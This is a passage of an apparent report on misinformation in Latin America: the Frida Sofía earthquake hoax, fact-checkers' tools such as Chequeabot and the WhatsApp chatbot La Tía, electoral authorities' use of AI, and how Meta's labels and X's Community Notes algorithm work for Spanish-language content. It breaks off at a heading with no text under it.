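The best-known false story of the earthquake came from television. At 09:18 on 20 September, a reporter for the broadcaster Televisa announced live that rescuers were talking to a girl under the ruins of the Enrique Rébsamen school, had passed her a hose to drink from and would have her out within minutes. Mexicans followed the rescue of "Frida Sofía" until 14:04 the next day, when the navy's undersecretary, Ángel Enrique Sarmiento, said that the navy had never known of such a girl and was sure she was not real. *Frida Sofía, crónica de un mito mediático en México* (Jiménez-Yañez, 2022) recounts that no parents were looking for her and the school had no pupil of that name.

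The navy's denial was odd because the navy had been Televisa's primary source, according to *Medios de comunicación y derecho a la información en Jalisco, 2017*. Lutz explains in *Rumores después del sismo de septiembre de 2017 en México* that the navy later admitted it had helped to spread the rumour, which discredited the government's campaign against rumours. Resilience's *Fighting misinformation in the aftermath of the Mexico City earthquake* describes the evidence for the rumour: a rescuer's account of a thermal scanner reading, and reports of moving fingers and a faint voice.

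Automated tools would probably have made things worse. The 2011 credibility model gave higher credibility to topics with links, active authors and many retweets, and Frida Sofía had plenty of each. A chatbot with web search would have found dozens of news reports, nearly all repeating the same few people at the school. Synthetic-media detectors would not have helped, since the footage was real. A matching program might have turned up "Monchito", a nine-year-old boy whom rescuers had supposedly been trying to reach after the 1985 earthquake and who did not exist either, but that would not have shown that nobody was under the rubble this time.

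A telephone call to the school's staff and a search for the parents could have exposed the story, and neither required access to the ruins. The Verificado19S standard would also have helped if Televisa had applied it strictly, because a voice and a heat reading are not sightings. However, two people said they had seen fingers, and their accounts might have satisfied the standard.

The rescuers were right to keep digging as long as a child might be alive, and an automatic "false" label on the first morning would have been reckless. A newsroom could have reported that rescuers believed they had found someone but that nobody had identified her. It could also have sent some of its cameras elsewhere, since the authorities had counted 209 damaged schools in the city.

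Officials in Chile ignored a tsunami that had happened, and officials in Mexico vouched for a girl who did not exist. A tool that weighs official sources heavily would have rejected true reports in the first case and accepted false ones in the second. It would be safer to record what each office said, when, and on what evidence, so that a person can see when several confirmations come from a single source.

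### COVID-19 claims in six countries

Epidemics last longer than earthquakes, so fact-checkers in one country can sometimes learn from those in another. Ceron, Gruszynski Sanseverino and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19 fake news diffusion across Latin America*, collected 102,379 tweets from the accounts of six fact-checkers between January and July 2020. Their program turned each tweet into a chain of words and counted how often one word followed another. After translating the Brazilian tweets from Portuguese, it kept the frequent words that appeared in at least three countries. The researchers read some of the tweets containing those words to identify the claims.

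The table gives the date of each fact-checker's first tweet on three of the topics.

| Fact-checker | Lemon | 5G | Bleach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chequeado (Argentina) | 12 March | 17 May | 3 March |
| Lupa (Brazil) | 5 March | 11 May | 13 March |
| Mala Espina Check (Chile) | none | 16 April | 4 February |
| ColombiaCheck (Colombia) | 18 March | 4 May | 11 March |
| El Sabueso (Mexico) | 19 March | 14 April | 16 March |
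| Efecto Cocuyo (Venezuela) | 17 March | 15 May | 27 February |

The claim that lemon juice protects against the virus reached five of the six fact-checkers within two weeks. The claim is as false in Mexico as in Brazil, so a tip line in Mexico City could have answered on 19 March with a translation of Lupa's check from 5 March. Election checks are harder to reuse because the rules on marking a ballot differ from country to country.

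The dates show when fact-checkers responded to a rumour, which may have arrived weeks earlier. The bleach column also reveals a weakness of the method. Ceron and colleagues trace the advice to drink bleach to Donald Trump's remark about injecting disinfectant, and write that it appeared first in Mexico. But Trump made that remark in late April, when all six fact-checkers had already tweeted about bleach, and Mexico's was the last to start. Some of the early tweets may have been about cleaning surfaces. A program that tracks a word can easily merge several claims, and one of these was deadly. The researchers cite the death of a five-year-old boy in the Argentine province of Neuquén who had taken chlorine dioxide, a bleaching agent.

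Twitter was also the wrong place to measure how far the rumours spread. *Disinformation and Covid-19* counted hoaxes that fact-checkers had debunked in the first half of 2020 and found that those in Latin America circulated mostly on Facebook.

*FacTeR-Check* (2021) presents a tool that comes closer to automating the Chilean hand count. It combines a search for similar texts with natural language inference, in which a model judges whether one text supports or contradicts another. Its developers used it to track COVID-19 hoaxes in Spanish tweets and found no large differences between Spanish-speaking countries. Fact-checkers' accounts responded only weakly to most of the hoaxes they examined. The developers found no fact-checker's tweet denying the claim that the World Health Organization had changed the definition of a pandemic in 2009, so a detection system that relied on such tweets would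 have missed it.

### How emergencies differ from elections

In the 2023 Chilean study, the same fact-checkers covered the 2019 protests, the pandemic, the drafting of a new constitution and the 2021 elections, which allows a direct comparison. They rated 62% of the election stories false or imprecise, compared with 57% for the protests and 67% for COVID-19. These shares depend on which stories the fact-checkers chose, but they give no sign that election and emergency fact-checking are fundamentally different. Rumours in an emergency could also be political. In the six-country study, Brazilian checks often concerned President Jair Bolsonaro, who played down the pandemic, and Argentine ones dealt with rumours about President Alberto Fernández and his strict lockdown.

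Mendoza and colleagues report that false stories took two hours to engage 3,000 Twitter users and true ones took six. That would leave fact-checkers little time in a crisis or an election, but the evidence is thin because very few threads can have engaged that many users. False stories drew 457 replies on average and true ones 485, and the largest false story drew 3,570. The language differed more clearly between the two settings. Conversations about the protests averaged 422 words, while those about the elections averaged 807 and named more people. In a crisis, a classifier trained on campaign posts would therefore have less text to work with and fewer of the names it had learned.

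The larger difference between elections and emergencies is that in the first hours of a disaster, the correct answer may not be known yet. Before an election, the law already states who may vote and what spoils a ballot, and afterwards fact-checkers can inspect the tally sheets. A tool used in emergencies therefore needs a category for "nobody knows". Most classifiers have only "true" and "false", so they will give an unresolved claim one of those labels.

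Fact-checks can also go out of date. In 2020, Colombian fact-checkers correctly told people that no COVID-19 vaccine was available to the public. By early 2021 that was no longer true, but a program that matches questions to existing fact-checks would still have sent the old answer to anyone who asked. Archives for emergencies need to record where each answer applies and when it expires. Once an answer expires, the program should send the question to a person.

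### Posts that ask for help

The most harmful error is to hide a real call for help. Such a post often comes from someone who rarely tweets, and it may contain exclamation marks, the word "we" and no link. Castillo and colleagues associated each of these features with low credibility in at least one of their two papers. Their models scored whole topics, so a few such messages would have little effect. If a developer applied the same cues to single posts, a trapped person's post would look less credible than the television channel's false reports about Frida Sofía.

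A simple calculation shows how sure a tool would have to be. Let p be the probability that a post is false, and c the harm of hiding a genuine post divided by the harm of leaving a false one up. Hiding the post is then justified only if

p > c / (1 + c)

Suppose hiding a genuine call for help does c times as much harm as sending volunteers to the wrong street. If both errors are equally bad, c is 1, and the tool should hide a message only when the probability that it is false is above 50%. If c is 100, the probability must be above 99%. The 2013 model reached about 70% precision on the predictions that passed its stricter cut-off, which would be enough only if c were below about 2.4.

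Measures that are mild in an election can be severe in an emergency. A candidate can usually make up for an hour of reduced reach the next day, but the same limit on a call for help could be fatal for someone who is running out of air. False calls for help are also harmful because they draw rescuers away from people who need them. Verificado19S dealt with both risks by sending a volunteer to check in person, and software can support that by grouping reports from the same address and passing the most urgent ones to whoever is nearest.

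## What fact-checkers and electoral authorities report about their own tools

The Verificado19S volunteers used software mostly to distribute work that people then did on foot. Latin American fact-checkers use their own tools in much the same way, with programs to transcribe, sort and search while journalists decide what is true. Electoral authorities have also begun to adopt AI, mainly to monitor social media and answer voters' questions. Most of the evidence about these tools comes from annual reports, interviews and grant applications by the organisations that build or run them. These organisations report numbers of users, hours and sources, but rarely report how many mistakes the tools make.

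### Chequeabot, from one developer to a suite

Accounts of when Chequeabot began differ, probably because they count different milestones. Sohr and Piccato (2024), both directors at Chequeado, date it to 2016. *Caso Chequeado con Inteligencia Artificial* (2020) describes a system that a single developer had started and the newsroom had used since 2017. Mantas (2021), in *Fact-checkers use automation to maximize their impact*, dates the launch to 2018. Chequeabot was originally meant to save journalists the many hours they spent reading newspapers and listening to speeches to find sentences to check.

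Chequeado's program scans more than 30 national and provincial news sources, transcripts of Congress and presidential speeches, according to the organisation's *Impartiality and equity policy*. Later versions added X accounts, television interviews and political shows. The provincial sources matter because the staff mainly follow Buenos Aires newspapers and the most popular political programmes. Pablo M. Fernández, Chequeado's director of editorial innovation, told El Cronista in *Los políticos mienten* that the tool helped correct this bias towards the capital. Journalists used its finds in the Monday meetings where they proposed stories.

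Chequeabot's claim detector ranks sentences by how checkable they look, but an editorial committee assesses the available material every day and chooses what to check. The committee leaves out opinions and promises unless they rest on verifiable data, and pays special attention to the highest officials, whoever they are. If a deputy said that poverty had fallen by 27 points and that the government loved the poor, only the claim about poverty would be considered for checking.

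Chequeado's Chequeabot suite had five tools and a team of 13 by about 2024, according to *Chequeabot*, the organisation's application to MIT Solve, a programme that supports social projects. One tool transcribes speeches and debates live, highlights checkable sentences and uses claim matching to link them to earlier fact-checks of the same claims. Chequeado had used it for more than ten live events. *On Fact-Checking Service* (Canavilhas and Ito, 2025), which draws on interviews with four fact-checking organisations, reports that the Brazilian fact-checker Lupa used Chequeabot in the 2022 presidential debates.

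Sohr and Piccato write that the software cut transcription time by 90% and that one person now does a job that used to take six. Going from six people to one cuts labour by 83%, so either that person also finishes sooner or the two figures measure different things. Neither figure includes the time spent correcting the transcript.

Another application, Monitoreo, collects posts from YouTube, TikTok, Telegram, Instagram, Facebook and what was then Twitter. Factchequeado, which Chequeado runs with Maldita.es, presented it in a June 2023 talk hosted by NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school. The program groups posts by topic and ranks them by how closely they resemble content fact-checkers have already examined, how relevant the topic is to fact-checkers and how far the post has spread. It then adjusts the ranking for each newsroom using journalists' feedback. Early topics included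 vaccination, the war in Ukraine and UFOs.

Ranking posts by how closely they resemble old fact-checks works better for falsehoods that recur in elections than for new rumours after a disaster. A new rumour can still rank highly because it is spreading fast, but by then many people have seen it.

In 2025 Chequeado rebuilt the whole suite, adding more AI functions and ways for teams to work together, according to its review of the year (Chequeado, 2025). It also built an AI assistant for newsrooms and adopted a policy on using AI. The review gives no accuracy figures from before and after the redesign, so readers cannot tell whether the new version finds claims better.

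It is also unclear how many organisations use Chequeabot. Chequeado's *About us* mentions six besides Chequeado, Sohr and Piccato mention seven, and the MIT Solve application gives "more than 10" in one place and "up to 13" in another. The 2025 review counts 38 organisations in six countries, but that figure covers all of Chequeado's technology. The totals probably mix regular users with organisations that tried a single tool. Users have included fact-checkers in Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Cuba, Peru, Venezuela and Spain. For the suite's free YouTube transcription tool, the application gives over three million users a year and later "more than a million people", so these figures, like the organisation counts, give only a rough idea of scale.

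### From one check in five to one in two

According to Mantas, Poynter found in 2019 that roughly one in five of Chequeado's fact-checks began with a claim that Chequeabot had detected. Chequeado later reported, in a passage that Canavilhas and Ito quote, that half of its 2020 checks of leaders' statements had started that way. The MIT Solve application, about four years later, also gives a figure of 50%, but for all the claims that Chequeado checks.

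The reported share of fact-checks that began with Chequeabot rose from a fifth in 2019 to half in 2020, but the actual rise may be smaller. The 2019 figure apparently covers all fact-checks, while the 2020 figure covers only checks of leaders' statements. If 40% of the 2019 checks were of leaders' statements, and these included every check that began with Chequeabot, then the share for leaders' statements was already half in 2019.

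These shares measure how much the newsroom relies on the tool. Chequeabot could miss most of the checkable sentences in the country without changing these shares, as long as editors found enough good ones among those it caught. The shares also don't show what journalists would have found without it. Several reporters would listen to a president's speech to Congress anyway, but they might all miss a claim in a newspaper from Salta.

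Chequeado could measure the effect of its list of suggested claims by switching the list off in randomly chosen weeks and comparing how many checks it published, how quickly, and about whom. It does not appear to have published such a comparison. In the MIT Solve application, it planned to survey user organisations before and after they adopted the platform, which would show whether they felt they had saved time.

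If half of all checks start with a program, the program influences whose statements get checked. A detector that favours sentences with numbers would send editors more claims by a candidate who quotes statistics than by one who talks about betrayal and greatness. The editorial committee can correct for this only if it knows what the ranking leaves out.

Chequeado does not appear to have published a recall or precision figure for Chequeabot either. The nearest thing is Fernández's remark to El Cronista that it found overlooked phrases "con un importante grado de exactitud" ("with a considerable degree of accuracy"). Tommasel's *Towards automated fact-checking* compared several ways of detecting checkable statements in Spanish and found that they performed about as well as the best methods for English. That result is encouraging, but it does not give Chequeabot's error rate.

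Chequeado showed that it can run an audit when it tested chatbots on President Milei's speech to Congress, and it could use the same speech to test Chequeabot. Two journalists could mark every checkable sentence in the transcript without seeing which ones the program highlighted. If, for example, they marked 60, the program highlighted 80, and 45 sentences were on both lists, recall would be 45 / 60, or 75%, and precision 45 / 80, or about 56%. This would take two people perhaps a day, and repeating it with a governor's speech would show whether the tool does as well outside the capital.

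Chequeado also has little incentive to publish its tools' mistakes. The MIT Solve page is a request for support, and Canavilhas and Ito note that Chequeado can earn money by selling the technology to other organisations. Its YouTube transcription tool has had a paid tier since 2025. These incentives don't make the usage figures false. Chequeabot's errors are also fairly minor. A wrongly highlighted sentence wastes a few seconds of a journalist's time, and a member of Chequeado's staff told Canavilhas and Ito that people always do the fact-checking. An error rate matters more for a tool that replies directly to the public.

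### La Tía and the blocked websites

On 9 June 2024, seven weeks before Venezuela's presidential election, the independent news site Efecto Cocuyo launched a fact-checking chatbot on WhatsApp called "La Tía del WhatsApp", after the stereotypical aunt who forwards hoaxes to the family group. The site had created the character in 2023, during the opposition's primary election, as an aunt who checks information before sharing it, according to Latin Times' *Tía de Whatsapp, Venezuela's fact-checking chatbot*. The fact-checking site Cazadores de Fake News soon launched a similar chatbot.

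When a user sends La Tía a picture, a video or a chain message, the program compares it with the fact-checks that Cocuyo Chequea, the site's verification unit, has already published. If it finds a match, it immediately sends back the verdict and the reasons. It can recognise a slightly altered meme, and it adds the new version to its database. When the program fails or the user isn't satisfied, a journalist replies instead. The staff call these journalists the "sobrinos", the aunt's nephews and nieces, according to Latin America Reports' *How AI is helping to fight disinformation in Venezuela's elections* (2024).

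La Tía can't hold a conversation. Jeanfreddy Gutiérrez, who coordinates the project, said that it "does not process language" and only recognises the type of content a user sends. This confused people who expected something like ChatGPT. Because La Tía can only send finished fact-checks, it can't make up a source the way Gemini did when Chequeado tested it. But it can send the wrong fact-check. If it then stores the mismatched item as another version of the old hoax, later copies will get the same wrong answer until a journalist notices.

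Efecto Cocuyo and Cazadores put so much work into WhatsApp because of censorship. By 22 July, internet providers had blocked 12 media and NGO websites during the campaign, including that of Cazadores. Readers needed a VPN, a service that gets around such blocks, to open a fact-check on a blocked site, but they could receive one through WhatsApp without a VPN. La Tía also sent subscribers a weekly summary of debunked stories in the voice of the comedian Ana Luisa Ces, so they could follow the work without visiting any website.

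Both chatbots used foreign phone numbers to guard against censorship and protect data. La Tía's number began with +57, Colombia's country code. A Venezuelan phone company can't disconnect a Colombian number, although the state could still try to block WhatsApp. The foreign number protects users less if police search their phones, because the conversation stays on the phone until the user deletes it.

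The danger to journalists grew after Venezuela's vote on 28 July. By mid-August the authorities had detained nine and charged four with terrorism, according to Global Voices' *Venezuelans use AI avatars and Instagram Live to fight back Maduro's repression* (2024). Efecto Cocuyo, Tal Cual, El Pitazo and other outlets responded with Operación Retuit, in which two AI-generated presenters read verified news so that no reporter had to appear on camera. In their first video, the presenters told viewers that they were AI-generated but that journalists had written the content. A synthetic-media detector would correctly mark these videos as artificial, but a platform that demoted every video marked this way would have hidden accurate news from people who had few other ways to get it.

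Gutiérrez told Latin America Reports that close to 80% of the content Cocuyo Chequea verified now came from the chatbot. This is a real gain, because fact-checkers had previously been almost "blind" to what circulated on WhatsApp and Telegram. It also means that the chatbot's users largely determine what gets checked. Someone who saves a fact-checker's number already has doubts about what the family group is sharing, so rumours that everyone in a group believes are less likely to reach the newsroom. Organised supporters of a candidate could also flood the chatbot with posts about a rival.

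Neither account of La Tía gives the number of messages it received, the share it answered automatically or how often it sent the wrong fact-check. If, for example, it answered 6,000 messages automatically and 3% of the matches were wrong, 180 replies would have given a verdict on a different claim, possibly days before the vote. Staff could estimate the actual error rate by rereading 300 randomly chosen automatic replies.

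### The Spanish chatbots

Maldita.es in Spain runs a similar chatbot but makes more use of the incoming messages. Its research coordinator, Pablo Hernández Escayola, told Canavilhas and Ito that the software matches pictures and videos even when someone has cropped a screenshot differently. Another program finds themes across all the messages and displays the most frequent ones on a separate screen, which staff use to spot a growing theme early and publish an explanation before the next variant appears. Hernández Escayola said that a newsroom that waits for each rumour can easily face seven more like it by the time it publishes.

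Maldita.es's WhatsApp chatbot stores data about the content people send but not about the senders, according to the European Press Prize's *Maldita.es' WhatsApp Chatbot to thrive a fact-checking operation on disinformation*. This is mainly a matter of privacy in Spain, but in Venezuela in 2024, a list of who had asked about which rumour could have put people in danger.

Hernández Escayola told Canavilhas and Ito in May 2024 that his team was also developing a feature that would write new answers to questions about the climate from Maldita's own articles. This would help when no single article matches the question. However, a generated sentence can misstate the article behind it, which can't happen when a chatbot sends the article itself. Factchequeado uses the same chatbot technology in the United States. In September 2024 it received $40,000 from a programme supported by Meta to improve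 its chatbot's handling of migration misinformation and scams (Factchequeado, 2024). Fact-checkers can no longer rely on Meta's support.

Newtral, another Spanish fact-checker, also takes requests through a WhatsApp chatbot and uses automatic transcription to check statements. Published descriptions of both Spanish services explain what the software does but, like those of La Tía, don't give a rate of wrong matches. That rate would be easier to measure in Spain, because newsrooms there don't have to work around blocked websites and arrests.

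### Thirteen electoral authorities

Electoral authorities mostly want to learn early what people are saying, because many of the rumours are about their own work and they have official channels for replying. Gómez and Martínez Elebi (2026) surveyed 13 authorities in ten countries and carried out seven interviews for *Inteligencia artificial y gestión electoral*. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, published the study in July. The study covers uses of AI from voter rolls to vote counting, and found that concern about misinformation was one of the main reasons for adopting AI.

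The table shows what the authorities reported about two kinds of use.

| Country | Monitoring or detecting misinformation | Answering the public |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Exploring | Chatbots in use |
| Bolivia | None | None |
| Chile | In use | Chatbot in use |
| Colombia | Electoral council exploring tools for oversight | AI in use at the Registraduría |
| Costa Rica | In use | Chatbot on candidates in use |
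| Dominican Republic | Pilot project | None |
| Ecuador | None | None |
| Mexico | Exploring deepfake detection | Exploring |
| Panama | Early-stage monitoring of campaigns and suspicious accounts | Considering a chatbot |
| Uruguay | None | None |

Chile's electoral service, Servel, uses AI to analyse online conversation. Servel reports that the tools detect risks early, identify patterns of disinformation or "toxic" communication, and help it plan its own campaigns. Costa Rica's electoral tribunal uses similar "social listening" software to follow trends and false stories. In the Dominican Republic, the Junta Central Electoral is testing a tool that tracks social media.

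Servel's most useful tool against misinformation may be one that Gómez and Martínez Elebi list under vote counting. It compares scanned tally sheets with the figures staff typed in and flags discrepancies. If staff correct a typing error before publishing the results, nobody can post a screenshot of it as proof of fraud. The tool doesn't correct mistakes that poll workers made on the sheets themselves.

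Mexico's INE is exploring deepfake detection and already uses AI to generate images and videos for its own communications. A detector that looked only for traces of AI would therefore flag the INE's own AI-generated videos as well as fakes that imitate its officials. The signed provenance data described earlier would be a better way to identify the institute's material, though forwarding the material on WhatsApp would remove that data.

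Colombia's two electoral authorities want AI for different purposes. The Consejo Nacional Electoral, which oversees campaigns, is exploring it for electoral oversight because of misinformation, manipulated content and security incidents. It also warned against relying entirely on automated systems, which can be biased or invent information. The Registraduría mainly wants to work faster. It built a program that checks more than 26 million signatures supporting candidates for duplicates and suspicious patterns, then passes those it flags to human reviewers. The Registraduría reports that this saved a great deal of time, but the study does not include the number of valid signatures it wrongly flagged.

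Bolivia's electoral tribunal said it lacked the technology. Ecuador's electoral council described its processes as highly digital but has only tested whether AI could help protect its computer network. Panama's electoral tribunal planned a chatbot for its last election but ran out of time and money. It also questions whether such tools justify their cost. That doubt is reasonable, since nobody has shown how many false stories they catch.

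The study does not cover Peru's electoral jury, the JNE, because Peru did not take part. The fake Cusco surveys in the JNE's name show that it has a use for monitoring, although exposing them did not require AI. Outside the state, Sohr and Piccato mention that the Peruvian news site OjoPúblico uses AI to produce fact-checks in indigenous languages. The large matching contests did not include these languages.

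Most of the people who answered the survey had a stake in the tools. Servel's reply came from its head of communications and the Registraduría's from the coordinator of its data analysis and AI group. They know the systems best but also have reason to present them well. The study's list of respondents names 11 of the 13 authorities, omitting Colombia's electoral council and the Dominican junta, although the country chapters describe both in some detail. Both have projects related to misinformation, so it would help to know who described them.

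### Aware of the risks, without a way to find the errors

Almost all the authorities raised concerns such as security, privacy, transparency or bias. Far fewer mentioned audits, outside control or remedies for people harmed by a tool. Gómez and Martínez Elebi call this a paradox. Several authorities already use AI without clear internal rules on what it may do or who is responsible for its mistakes.

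In Costa Rica, some officials use AI tools on their own initiative for tasks such as planning deliveries of electoral material, but the electoral tribunal still lacks settled guidelines. Panama's tribunal has neither specific guidelines nor a formal ethical or legal review. The Dominican electoral junta is going ahead with its pilot under looser arrangements for assessing risk and informing the public than the country's electoral court recommends. Chile, Mexico and Colombia's Registraduría have gone further. At Mexico's INE, a multidisciplinary group reviews each proposed tool before anyone uses it. The Registraduría has a procedure for redress, although the risk it worries about most is damage to its own reputation.

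Reviewing a tool before launch can show that it is likely to make mistakes, but it can't identify a particular mistake afterwards. Suppose a woman in San José posts that her polling station opened two hours late, and the tribunal's software labels the post as disinformation about the vote. An official who trusts the software may publicly deny something that happened. To get the denial corrected, the woman would have to know why the tribunal issued it, and officials there would need a record of what the software flagged and who reviewed it to trace the error.

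The study could not fill this gap because its questionnaire had no questions about accuracy, such as how many alerts a tool produced, how many of them reviewers rejected or which false stories it missed. The questions covered whether authorities assessed risks, which kinds of risk they considered, whether they had a redress procedure and how they informed the public.

Servel could partly estimate its software's recall from its archive of refuted stories, if it still keeps one. For each story, staff would check whether the software had raised an alert before they heard about it from a journalist, a party or a voter. If the software had found 30 of 50 stories first, it would have caught 60% of the false stories that Servel considered worth refuting. The real recall would probably be lower, because the archive doesn't include stories that nobody noticed. But even this rough figure would help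 Panama's tribunal decide whether to spend money on such a tool more than any answer in the survey would.

Gómez and Martínez Elebi recommend that authorities without AI monitoring make adopting it a priority. Their evidence shows that many authorities want it, which is a weaker argument than evidence that it works. Their advice to assess risks before each launch and provide redress is better founded and should come first. A small authority might also do well to start with a tip line, which at least brings in messages from private chats.

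Electoral authorities also have a conflict of interest that fact-checkers mostly avoid. In Argentina, the authorities' concerns include narratives that could weaken public trust in the electoral process. Some of these narratives are false, but others are accurate complaints about late ballots or badly completed forms. A program that looks for hostile messages about an electoral authority can't distinguish between the two, and the official who reviews its alerts works for the authority being criticized.

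### A court that can order removals

The consequences of an alert depend on what the authority can do with it. Servel described using its analysis to detect risks and guide its campaigns. Brazil's Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (TSE) regulates elections, judges disputes about them, and can order platforms to take content down.

In February 2024 the TSE added AI to its rules on election advertising. The rules ban deepfakes that deceptively simulate real people and require a clear notice on any campaign material that AI has made or altered. In audio messages, the notice must be audible. Campaigns may not use chatbots to make voters believe they are talking to a person. Platforms must act quickly against clearly unlawful or misleading content, including harmful uses of AI. Gómez and Martínez Elebi consider this the strongest set of such rules in the region.

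The notice requirement makes some cases easier to judge, because an official can establish that a campaign video is AI-made and unlabelled without deciding whether its message is true. It does little about videos from anonymous accounts, whose owners have no reason to add a notice. Someone still has to show that these videos are fake, as the judges in Buenos Aires did with the Macri clip.

The survey of 13 authorities did not include Brazil's court, the TSE, and the study describes the court's legal powers but not the software it uses to find posts. That software matters more in Brazil than in Chile. If Servel's program wrongly flags an accurate complaint, the post stays online and other people can still confirm it, but if the TSE acts on a similar alert, the complaint may disappear during the only hours in which anyone could investigate it. A judge can prevent this by reading the post first,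 if there are few enough alerts to read.

The TSE also runs the elections and supplies the voting machines, so it sometimes has to judge claims about its own equipment. Most viral stories about machines switching votes are false. But if a machine in Recife broke down, a voter who posted about it would depend on the court to recognise within hours that the post was true.

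## Platform labels and crowd notes: what the data show for Spanish

Brazil's electoral court can order platforms to delete posts, but platforms also act on false posts under their own rules, often by labelling them instead of deleting them. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, labels posts in Latin America based on professional fact-checks. X shows Community Notes, which are corrections that users write and rate. In September 2026 Meta began testing its own version of these notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries, as a step towards ending its fact-checking programme there. X's public data give some idea of what to expect. X used to publish a smaller share of Spanish notes than of English ones. By 2025 it was publishing a slightly larger share, but there were still far fewer notes in Spanish.

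### One fact-check, many labels

Meta launched its fact-checking programme in 2016. According to LatamChequea (2026), 14 organisations in the region take part, all certified by the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which sets professional standards.

Software picks out posts that may be false, users can report others, and fact-checkers can find their own. A fact-checker then chooses a post to investigate and rate. If the rating is "false", "altered" or "partly false", Meta adds a notice to the post. It may also show the post to fewer people, stop recommending it and refuse to run it as an advertisement. Meta notifies the person who posted it, who can appeal, according to *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, a March 2026 opinion by the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation. Meta, not the fact-checkers, decides whether to delete posts or punish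 accounts, as Derechos Digitales' *Comentarios a Consejo Asesor de Contenido de Meta sobre notas comunitarias* (2025) emphasises. Meta also has a separate process for removing content, which uses matching banks.

The programme reaches many posts because, once a fact-checker has rated one, software looks for copies and labels them immediately. If a Guatemalan fact-checker rated a Facebook post with the altered tally sheet from 2023, Meta could label a thousand other posts of the same picture without anyone reading them. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) reports that Meta attached fact-check labels to 49.34 million items in the European Union in 2025. That total counts every labelled copy, so the number of separate falsehoods was much smaller. It also doesn't show how many labels were correct.

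The programme has large gaps. The Oversight Board found in an earlier opinion that fact-checkers never review the overwhelming majority of posts in their queues. Meta also exempts politicians' speech from fact-checking. If a presidential candidate in Peru falsely claims on Facebook that the count was rigged, a fact-checker can publish an article about the claim, but Meta will not label the candidate's post.

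Posts from abroad are another problem, because Meta discourages fact-checkers from labelling publishers outside their own country. If a Spanish-language page in Miami posts a false story about Mexico's election, Americans may see a Community Note on it, since Meta's US programme accepts notes in Spanish. Mexicans won't see the note, because Meta shows notes only in countries where it has fully launched them.

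### How the bridging algorithm scores a note

On X, contributors the company has admitted can rate proposed notes, and those who have helped enough notes reach a decision can also write them. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. It identifies these people with a bridging algorithm that uses only their ratings of earlier notes. Meta built its system on the same open-source code.

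Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, give the formula at the centre of that code. It predicts how rater u will rate note n, where "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is a baseline for all ratings.
- i_u is higher for raters who tend to call notes helpful.
- i_n is higher for notes that people find helpful whatever their viewpoint.
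- f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a line with two sides. Their product is positive if they are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

The program looks for the values that best reproduce all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on i_n is five times as heavy as the one on f_n, so if either helpfulness or viewpoint could explain a note's support, the program tends to attribute it to viewpoint. X then publishes notes that have a high enough i_n, have an f_n between −0.5 and 0.5, and pass several other filters.

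Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 Colombians rate two notes. One corrects the claim that fraud gave Abelardo de la Espriella 635,000 votes, and the other warns about a fake bank giveaway. The program has used past ratings to place 80 of the raters on one side, with f_u = 1, and 20 on the other, with f_u = −1. Most of De la Espriella's supporters happen to be among the 80. To simplify the arithmetic, let μ be 0.4, ignore the penalties and the differences in generosity between raters, and set the cut-off for i_n at 0.3.

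| Note | "Helpful" among the 80 | "Helpful" among the 20 | Total | i_n | f_n | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud claim | 76 (95%) | 2 (10%) | 78 | 0.125 | 0.425 | Hidden |
| Fake giveaway | 60 (75%) | 15 (75%) | 75 | 0.35 | 0 | Published |

For the fraud note, the two sides' average ratings give two equations:

0.95 = 0.4 + i_n + f_n

0.10 = 0.4 + i_n − f_n

Averaging them gives 0.525 = 0.4 + i_n, so i_n is 0.125, well below the cut-off. The note stays hidden even though 78 people found it helpful, three more than for the giveaway note. Only support from the other side would help, because the calculation depends on each side's average, and another 800 raters who share the majority's view would not change the majority's.

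This protects against a majority that wants to publish a misleading note about its opponents. But the formula has no term for whether a note is true, so a minority can also block an accurate correction it dislikes.

### Elections are hard to bridge

The results on X fit this pattern. In data from June 2026, Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had published 27.2% of notes about scams but only 7.4% of those about elections, compared with 10.85% of all notes. They sorted notes by English keywords, so these figures are weak evidence about notes in Spanish. Their word stems match "fraude" but not "elecciones", so a note reading "No hubo fraude en las elecciones" ("There was no fraud in the elections") would count as one about scams.

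The Oversight Board cites a study of misleading X posts about US elections for which accurate notes had been written. Users never saw the notes on 74% of those posts.

X's model also represents all disagreement along a single line. Andreou and Sirivianos tested this by adding a second line, which improved predictions of ratings they had held back. They interpret the original line as left against right and the new one as trust in institutions. They then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided people politically. X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second line, but 11.7% of those that caused the most.

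This could matter a great deal for Latin American elections, because a correction about vote counting usually cites the electoral authority. Left-wing and right-wing voters who distrust Colombia's Registraduría may both reject a note that links to it. However, the notes that divided people over institutions also had lower helpfulness scores in both versions of the model, so a second line would not get them published unless X also changed its rule.

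The main division among contributors may not be political. An expert told the Oversight Board that contributors in a divided country might mostly disagree about memes or a football star, and the program would then treat that as the divide to bridge. If Argentine contributors split over football more consistently than over Javier Milei, a note could pass with support from fans of rival clubs who all voted for him.

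### Different rules for newer communities

X uses several versions of the algorithm, which complicates comparisons between languages. *Community Notes* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) describes five. The Core model covers places where the programme is well established, such as the United States, while Expansion and ExpansionPlus cover places that joined more recently. The Group model is for communities that don't use English, and CoreWithTopics applies to a fixed list of subjects. The versions for newer and non-English communities make it easier to publish a note with fewer participants.

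If X publishes 9% of Spanish notes and 8% of English ones, the Spanish notes may be better, or the test for publishing them may be easier to pass. The published figures cannot distinguish between these explanations.

For small languages, the main obstacle to publishing notes seems to be a lack of raters. Notes in Greek had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. X published 7.76% of the Greek notes, and Andreou and Sirivianos estimate that this would rise to 11.68% if Greek notes had the same spread of ratings as notes in general. The researchers have no separate result for Spanish because their program, which identified languages by letters and accents, put most Spanish notes in the Portuguese group.

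### Two counts of Spanish notes

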